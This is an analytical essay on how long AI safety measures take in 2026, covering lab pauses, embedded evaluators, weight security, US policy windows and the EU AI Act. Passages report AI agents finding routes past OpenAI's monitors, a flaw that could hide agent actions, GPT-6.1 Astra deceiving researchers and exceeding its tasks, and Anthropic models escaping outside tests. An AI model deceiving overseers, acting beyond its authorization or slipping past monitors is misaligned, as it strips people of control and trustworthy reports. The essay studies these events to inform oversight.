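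OpenAI patched what it found and resumed on 1 October. It reported that none of the routes its agents discovered would have let them reach the internet easily while hiding from its monitors. This is reassuring about the known routes, but while eleven days is long enough to repair known holes, it is probably too short to establish that few others remain. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

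### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October but cancelled in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done.

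Only weeks before, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. It had built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets placed in the surrounding systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never tried. Good results for one model are evidently a poor guide to its successor's behavior, so the company has to repeat the work for each new model. Tests can also miss the problem. Anthropic wrote in September that its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed.

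Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra did not delay OpenAI for long. By 27 October it had released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the Critical threshold, to all ChatGPT users on the Plus, Pro and Enterprise plans, with the protections it had built for Astra. OpenAI reports that Terra matches the original Astra on a test of professional tasks, at a tenth of the price per token (the unit of text by which companies charge). GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, less than two months after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

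The cancellation was still a safeguard, because it kept a model the company distrusted away from the public. But it did little to delay more capable models, so it gave slower measures almost no extra time.

### Amodei's request for more time

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive asked for a longer delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate the development of its own successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

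He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when open letters first called for one. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later systems. Today's models do show these behaviours. He believes that spending "even an extra year or two" on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anthropic's experiment with faulty training environments, for example, would not have been possible on the models of 2023.

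The invented forecasters from the first section illustrate how an extra year or two could help slower safeguards. Work on the three-year measure begins in January 2027, and Forecaster A gives it a 35% chance of being ready in time. If pacing made every date in A's forecast one year later, that chance would rise to 45%, and a two-year delay would raise it to 60%. Forecaster B's chance would rise from 88% to 92% with one extra year and to 95% with two. The delay is therefore far more valuable to someone who expects AI soon, although it postpones the medical and economic benefits by the same year or two for both forecasters.

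Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He does not insist on this order, but he considers the evaluators essential for checking any promise to slow down.

### Evaluators inside the companies

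An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Ordinary outside testers usually receive a finished model and a few weeks to examine it. Embedded evaluators would also look at how the company trains its models, check that it follows its own safety rules and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic committed to this step in the essay. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "we will do the same". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with the essay but did not make that promise. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the voluntary White House accord of late September, which includes outside auditing.

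On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models.

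Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

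The right to publish was the hardest point to settle. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. An evaluator may need to discuss those very secrets, because a technique that makes a model better can also make it more dangerous. METR's November report on Anthropic's research speed came from a separate project, as ETV Bharat notes, but it has already shown how much readers lose when a company removes the evidence behind a finding.

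OpenAI took longer and agreed to less. On 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise, it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not provide the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI is retreating from the pledge, though he hopes this first phase will lead to the promised access.

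A willing company can therefore have embedded evaluators in place in one to several months, soon enough to be useful even if AI research is automated in 2027. Embedded evaluators can also speed up later measures, since a regulator could adopt their working arrangements for access and redaction instead of designing new ones.

Outside evaluators cannot order a company to stop. Their influence depends on others acting on what they publish, and a company that dislikes their conclusions can choose different evaluators next time or end their access. Ending access would damage the company's reputation, which may be enough to deter it in an ordinary year but not when a rival is close behind.

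### Protecting models from theft

A pause gains little if somebody steals the model and carries on. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five levels of security according to the strongest attacker that a company could probably keep out:

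1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and company insiders
4. ordinary operations by leading state agencies
5. the highest-priority operations of the most capable states

An attacker at the fifth level might employ a thousand experts for several years and spend up to a billion dollars on a single theft. Stopping such an attacker would require changes to hardware and buildings as well as software. RAND's proposals include completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on how fast data can leave them, and new hardware that lets people use a model without exposing its weights. Much of this did not exist in usable form in 2024. Nevo and colleagues expected that reaching the fifth level would take at least five years and require help from national security agencies.

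Companies can do some of the work much sooner. In early April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because Claude Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless specifically allowed. Most teams met their targets by early summer.

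This serious effort took about three months, but Anthropic concentrated on its own systems and paid too little attention to tests run by outside firms. Its models escaped during such tests in the incidents it disclosed in July.

The leading companies still seem to be well short of the fifth level. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4, it aimed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers and did not claim to stop a state that specifically targeted it. In OpenAI's tests in September 2026, the company's own agents could move between its systems and reach the live internet. The tests were not a rating on RAND's scale, but they showed that OpenAI did not have the isolated networks that the fifth level requires. AI agents also add the threat that a model may try to get out by itself, which RAND's levels do not directly measure because they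 rank attackers trying to steal the weights. Some defences, such as blocking outgoing traffic, work against both threats.

If a company had started a five-year security programme when RAND's report appeared in May 2024, it would finish in the middle of 2029. If we spread the first section's forecasts evenly within each year, Forecaster A would give the company a 40% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, and Forecaster B would give it 90%. If the company starts in January 2027, the chances fall to about 27% and 81%. Someone who shares A's expectations should probably put the quicker improvements first and prepare for the possibility that a determined state can steal the most capable models.

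AI may shorten the programme. OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, and in September its agents needed only days to find several flaws that its staff had missed. AI would help most with software. New chips and secure buildings would still take time to design and construct, and AI will help attackers too.

### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Most of these measures are voluntary, and a company can reverse them about as fast as it adopted them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included the company's best-known safety promise, a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the models it was building. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies on published plans for safety work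 and regular reports on risk.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. If the most careful company stops and the others don't, the others will build the most powerful systems, and the careful one will lose its influence over how that happens. Chris Painter of METR sympathized somewhat with the decision but took it as a sign that methods for assessing and limiting risk were falling behind. He also worried that without firm thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

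The argument from competition is reasonable for each company, but every company can make it, and the result is bad for all of them. A company with a comfortable lead can pause without losing much and may not need a pledge to do so. The pledge matters when a rival is close, which is when Anthropic no longer considers itself bound by it.

Within six months of dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic had nonetheless frozen its training environments, halted outside tests and stopped its riskier RL work. It later postponed the start of its next training run. OpenAI, which still had a written rule about halting, behaved in much the same way. These pauses were short and neither company gave up its position, so they don't show that such pledges are unimportant. A six-month pause would be a much harder test, particularly with so much money at stake. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's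 shares were due to begin trading, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

In August, Anthropic called for the whole industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four forms such a mechanism could take. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause in certain conditions, or let a single auditor test all their models and promise to pause if any model failed. The law could also require companies to test their models and pause if they found dangerous capabilities.

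The pauses of 2026 were voluntary. A pause that relies on outside auditors may be closer to happening than it looks, because METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But the companies have not promised that a failure at one would stop the others. Competitors who agree to limit their output may break antitrust law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

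In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also urges companies to set standards voluntarily while governments work on regulation. An editorial in the same newspaper, *Let AI safety catch up*, proposes that governments make the evaluators' access mandatory. A company could then no longer withdraw access when competition became fierce, and the requirement would also cover whichever companies are leading in 2035. Anthropic needed 33 days to give METR access, but a legislature would need much longer to make every other company do the same.

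## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that AI agents had broken into its systems. Over the next eleven weeks, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks, and six technology executives signed an accord with President Trump. Very little of this required developers of advanced AI to do anything. In early December, Congress still had not agreed on what a law should contain.

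### How policy windows open and close

John Kingdon presented his theory of policy windows in the 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who survey later research on the theory, say it explains how governments make policy when people can understand the same problem in several ways. Kingdon described three streams of activity. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to see as problems. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists may work on for years before any politician asks for them. The politics stream covers who holds office, what interest groups want and what Kingdon called the "national mood".

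A policy window is a chance to join all three, and the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* stresses that it is short. Like the parents in the first section who want a pedestrian crossing, reformers need a plan ready before the window opens. *Travelling Far and Wide*, which applies the theory to autocracies, explains that somebody in office must also take up the plan and try to build a majority. Even then, the plan may fail.

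Some policy windows open on a known date, such as the start of a new parliament, while others follow an accident. The Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* summarises Kingdon's view that windows close because the crisis passes, the problem seems to be fixed, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges.

The theory is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because any inaction can be explained by saying that some stream was not ready. But it separates two explanations for inaction that call for different remedies. If nobody has a workable proposal, experts should write one, but more drafting will not help if the people in power don't want the proposal.

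### Eleven weeks of announcements

The table counts the days from Hugging Face's disclosure to each step.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Step | Legal force | When work on it began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | 55 | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Binding on auditors, not on developers | Before the attack |
| By 11 September | 57 | Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | Sets no rules | After the attack |
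| 18 September | 64 | Executive order by California's governor | Binding on state agencies | After the attack |
| 25 September | 71 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Voluntary | Unclear |
| 29 September | 75 | White House accord | Voluntary | Apparently after the attack |
| 30 September | 76 | Confirmation of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Sets no rules | Before OpenAI admitted its role |

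California could act early because State Senator Jerry McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had introduced its bills in early 2025. In election years, the legislature finishes its work at the end of August and the governor has until the end of September to sign or veto bills, so Gavin Newsom would have had to decide that month even if the attack had not happened. He had vetoed a broader AI bill in 2024, and the attack may have made him more willing to sign these.

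In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Bauer-Kahan argued for California's laws by saying that the industry should not "grade its own homework". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the two laws. Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may carry out audits that check compliance with state law. They may not review their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for ten years. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-credentialed "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires developers to have an audit, but one gives them an incentive, because an audit can help a company limit its liability for harm.

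According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. This concern about acting early is reasonable, although the state left itself plenty of time to adjust.

Compulsory registration starts on 1 January 2029, more than two years after Newsom signed the bills and almost four years after they were introduced. Forecaster A, the invented forecaster from the first section who expects transformative AI soon, gives a 45% chance that it will arrive after that date. Forecaster B, who expects it late, gives 92%. Newsom's executive order brings some of the deadlines forward by about a year. If the whole scheme started a year early, the chances of it starting before transformative AI arrives would rise to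 60% and 95%. But an executive order can only speed up the state's agencies. It can't change the start date of the ban on unregistered auditors, which the statute sets.

The order's proposals for later steps may matter more than its immediate measures. It convenes experts to recommend stronger laws, and it raises the possibility of placing verification organizations inside the leading AI companies and of having a government-verified "kill switch" for shutting down an AI system. These ideas are much more relevant to the problem that the July attack exposed than a register of auditors is.

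The agreement with China came on 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the new dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which promise talks on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text to "AI". Both mention the "next exchange", so officials had probably already begun talking. Trump and Xi had also met in May. The attack may have sped up the agreement, but it wasn't the only cause.

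Four days later, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord left room for future regulation but consisted largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. A voluntary accord has a short lead time because it needs only signatures.

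Inquiries can collect evidence for later laws, but they don't restrain anyone in the meantime. The inquiries in 2026 moved at different speeds. Senator Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened his by 11 September, in direct response to the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reported on 30 September that an official had confirmed the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called on 14 September for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A government update a week earlier had listed no bill on frontier AI (the most capable systems).

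### What followed from October to December

By the middle of September, Congress had missed its first chance to pass an AI bill. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on one. The next day, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, told them that Congress certainly could not pass an AI bill before the elections and probably could not in the "lame duck" weeks between the elections and the new Congress. He planned to ask for unanimous consent to a kill-switch bill because he saw nothing else that could pass soon.

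Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, had meanwhile been negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By 29 September their talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

The US elections of 3 November created a second opportunity to act on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. House members from both parties then formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to help write bills and assess the causes of future AI incidents.

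But the new majority had no agreed plan. By 4 December, 141 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, AP found no consensus on whether the core of a bill should be federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports or something else. Lawmakers also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws. Some incoming committee leaders opposed a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January has to start again.

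Trump and Xi kept to the November date for their next leader-level exchange. Before their meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

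The leaders met for an hour on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement addresses a serious danger, but not the one that the July attack exposed. The two governments had announced the incident channel 55 days before the meeting, but on the day they met they had still not settled its details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

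Washington moved faster on chips. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a binding interim rule to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Officials may have been working on the rule for some time, but it showed that the administration could issue binding rules about AI when it wanted to. Leaders of both parties in the House also backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Congress had a scandal, existing bills to draw on, and a law it passes every year that could carry the restrictions, which is very close to the conditions Kingdon describes.

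### Trump's reasons, and what held Congress back

Trump gave his fullest explanation in a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that he called AI almost entirely good, with some bad elements that people had to handle carefully. He did not want to do anything that could destroy its potential to make people richer. He boasted of America's lead and vowed to prevent any "globalist" regulation that might control or hold back the technology. In September he had been reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve that lead. AP reports that he also regards the industry as an engine of the American stock market.

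The argument about America's lead is stronger against rules that bind only American companies than against rules that would bind both countries equally. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi asked in Shenzhen for the two countries to coordinate on safety, which is well short of offering to limit China's own developers. Trump could reply that nobody can check whether China is complying, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what a company is training inside it. That is a real difficulty and a reason to develop better ways of checking. The argument about America's lead is also in tension with his administration's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers.

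Public opinion was not the obstacle to a federal law. In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Congress also had proposals to consider. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, a month before the attack. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power is much stronger than any that governments adopted in 2026.

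Congress arguably had too many proposals. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. Other members wanted kill switches or the right to sue over damage that AI agents cause. Kingdon observed that a policy window closes when no single proposal emerges, which fits the autumn of 2026 well.

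The other obstacle was the president, who is as much a part of the politics stream as the voters are. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to his opposition. Senate Democrats have 56 seats, so they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House.

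Congress can find majorities of that size for some AI bills. On 9 November, 73 senators voted to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The White House had also included limiting electricity costs in the list of legislative aims it issued in March. According to AP, the list also covered children, copyright, censorship and education, but not the control of dangerous systems. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats align their bills with the list, though he doubts this would satisfy their voters.

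The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to satisfy both sides. Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is reworking it so that it overrides only weaker state laws and requires audits of recursive self-improvement. The new version would do more about the danger that METR's November report described. But Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill would then be less likely to win enough Republican votes to override a veto.

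Congress has not yet sent Trump a bill, so it is hard to say how much each obstacle mattered. He might drop his opposition if a popular bill reached him. More proposals would do little to help while members can't agree on any of the existing ones.

### OpenAI's case for acting at once

On 9 September, OpenAI made its own case for acting quickly. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, warns of "a closing window to establish durable safeguards" before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it (Lehane, 2026). He notes that AI is already speeding up AI research, and he expects other developers around the world, including makers of open models that anyone can download, to increasingly match what only a few laboratories can do today. He therefore argues that Congress should pass mandatory national rules before it adjourns, even if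 they are imperfect, because waiting is now the greater risk.

He wants the rules to include common tests, independent assessments, incident reports and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. The rules would depend on what a model can do and apply only to the handful of companies at the frontier.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this. One national law would be simpler for it than a different law in every state, and it asks for a single national regime in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Mandatory rules would also stop rivals from saving money by skipping safety work. Lehane's exemption for small developers is evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI wants to keep newcomers out. However, he announced support for California's two auditing bills in his essay only after the legislature had passed them, on the day Newsom signed them. OpenAI had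 not supported some of the state's earlier bills, and he attributes the change to the recent jump in capabilities. He endorsed no particular federal bill. Support for one that would burden the company, such as by creating a power to suspend its models, would be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions.

Groups with no products to sell had made similar arguments before the attack. On 1 July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel warned that the opportunity to write common rules might not last, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). A year earlier, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, had published its scenarios for the next decade of AI. The think tank's *The closing window for AI governance* argues that slow lawmaking will become a bigger problem if AI accelerates its own development, because new rules could then be obsolete within months of taking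 effect.

The centre draws a more cautious lesson than Lehane. It worries that the EU's AI Act may be premature and could lock institutions into an approach that does not suit how AI develops. Instead of legislating quickly, it wants governments to hire technical experts, make their rules easier to change and plan with quantified scenarios. It also suspected that serious international cooperation might become possible only after serious incidents. The events of 2026 partly support this, since the incidents happened but cooperation was limited to a dialogue, a channel and an agreement on military decisions.

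Lehane's "window" combines two separate ideas, a policy window in Kingdon's sense and a feasibility deadline. A policy window can reopen, as it did in November, seven weeks after reporters had pronounced it shut. But if AI outpaces the institutions that govern it, the deadline will have passed, and another election or scandal will not bring the opportunity back. How soon that might happen depends on when transformative AI arrives, and the political events of 2026 provide almost no evidence about that date.

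The advocacy group Irreplaceable, run by Phil Aroneanu, is campaigning to halt all frontier AI development, partly to give a slow Congress time to write good laws. But a binding halt would itself require a law or an order, so it would depend on the same president and the same divided Congress.

### Who will be in office

The American electoral calendar is fixed, so the arrival date determines which officials will have to respond.

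| Arrival | President | Congress | Presidential elections before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Trump | The one elected in November 2026 | None |
| 2029 | Trump until 20 January, then the winner of the 2028 election | The one elected in 2028 | One |
| 2035 | The winner of the 2032 election | The one elected in 2034 | Two |

If transformative AI arrives in 2027, any new federal law will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress to override his veto. States can act without him, and New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI. California will have a new governor from January 2027, who can speed up or revoke Newsom's executive order.

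The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so a new president would almost certainly be in office if transformative AI arrived in 2029. Forecaster A gives about a 55% chance that it will arrive before Trump leaves, and Forecaster B gives about 8%. Suppose a federal law takes one year to put into effect and only the next president would sign it. If work starts in January 2029 instead of January 2027, the chance that the law takes effect before AI arrives falls from 60% to 35% on A's forecast and from 95% to 88% on B's. A therefore has to persuade Trump, find the votes to override his veto, or work through states and companies, while B can wait for a friendlier president.

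A new president would also need time to appoint officials and learn what the old ones knew. If transformative AI arrived in the spring of 2029, it could come when the government is least prepared, even if the winner had campaigned on AI safety. Agreements that depend on personal relations would also be at risk once Trump leaves office in January 2029. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

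By 2035, voters will have chosen the whole House four more times and filled every Senate seat at least once. The winner of the 2028 election could still be president, in the seventh year of two terms, but nobody can count on that. Whether a policy lasts that long will depend largely on its legal form. A new president can ignore Trump's accord or cancel an executive order on the first day, whereas a statute stays in force until a later Congress changes it. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2027 loses little by settling for an accord, provided the companies keep to it, because the president who signed it will still be in office. Someone who expects it in 2035 has much better reason to hold out for a statute, and has time to try again if the first attempt fails.

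## The EU AI Act: how long a law takes

A statute outlasts the politicians who pass it, but it takes much longer to make than an accord. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It could not enforce the Act's rules on the most advanced models until August 2026, more than five years later, and some of the Act's other duties will not start until August 2028.

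The Act bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants or controls a safety function in a medical device. Chatbots must be identified as machines, and deepfakes must be labelled. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, with the strictest requirements for models that pose a "systemic risk".

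### Seven years from the first draft to the last duty

An EU law must be approved by both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. The table lists each step of the Act, with times rounded to the month.

| Step | Date | Since the previous step | Since the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 21 April 2021 | | |
| Council's position | 6 December 2022 | 19 months | 1 year 7 months |
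| Parliament's position | 14 June 2023 | 6 months | 2 years 2 months |
| Provisional agreement | 9 December 2023 | 6 months | 2 years 8 months |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 8 months | 3 years 3 months |
| Bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 6 months | 3 years 9 months |
| General-purpose duties apply | 2 August 2025 | 6 months | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission can enforce them | 2 August 2026 | 12 months | 5 years 3 months |
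| High-risk duties for listed uses | 2 December 2027 | 16 months | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 8 months | 7 years 3 months |

The EU institutions took 39 months to write the law, and the first high-risk duties will start 40 months later. When Parliament approved the text in March 2024, the Future of Privacy Forum expected the Act to enter into force in May or June (*EU AI Act Timeline*, 2024). But the remaining formalities, which were legal and linguistic checks, the Council's final vote and publication, took until July, and the Act entered into force in August.

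### The rules that ChatGPT forced into the Act

The 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its purpose. This works for a program that sorts job applications, because its maker knows what the program is for, but it works badly for a model that can also write computer viruses and help with homework.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) recounts how the chatbot's popularity surprised EU legislators. But members of Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The Council's text already had a section on general-purpose AI, but it left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later.

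Parliament then had to decide what to do about models like the one behind ChatGPT. Inside Privacy, in *EU AI policy and regulation* (2023), had expected Parliament's position by March 2023. In mid-April, Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported that the law would clearly include such models but that nobody yet knew how. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June, about three months late. Working out rules for these models probably caused part of the delay, though members were also arguing about facial recognition.

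The final negotiations almost failed over the same issue. They were on schedule until 10 November 2023, when France, Germany and other large countries asked the negotiators to withdraw the planned rules for general-purpose models, as IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* explains. These countries feared the rules would hurt European start-ups such as France's Mistral. Parliament's representatives walked out. Kai Zenner, who advised a German member, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that on that day he would have put the law's chance of passing at "maybe 0% or 10%". A meeting on 27 November made no progress on the issue, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The two sides reached a deal on 9 December, three days after the date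 they had set for their last round of talks.

ChatGPT's arrival therefore seems to have delayed the Act by about three months in Parliament and by only days at the end. The danger of losing the law altogether was more serious than the delay. Europe was to elect a new Parliament in June 2024, and if the negotiators had failed to reach a deal, the matter would have passed to new members and a new Commission.

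The compromise also left much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted after the Act entered into force. The code was due in May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply.

The new duties began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release and became enforceable after 44 months. Counting from the original proposal adds 19 months to each figure. Legislators could add the rules to a bill that was already well advanced, which suggests that a law written too early for a new technology may still save time when the technology arrives, if legislators are willing to rewrite it.

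### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products. The delay came mainly from a shortage of technical standards.

The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Engineers cannot test for a word like "appropriate", so European standards bodies turn such requirements into procedures and measurements. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two main bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025. They missed that date, and companies faced an August 2026 deadline without knowing exactly what would count as compliance.

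National governments were late as well. Each had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and many missed the deadline. Hanane Taidi, whose trade association represents product-testing firms, told Euronews (2025) that those firms could not obtain official status until the national structures existed. Until then, companies that need an outside assessment of their products would have had nobody to carry it out.

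The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months and those for products by 12. It attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

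According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission wanted to tie the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. The Commission's approach would have spared companies from guessing what the law required, but it would also have let a slow standards committee delay the law. Fixed dates keep the committees under pressure, but if the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between another postponement and duties that few companies know how to meet.

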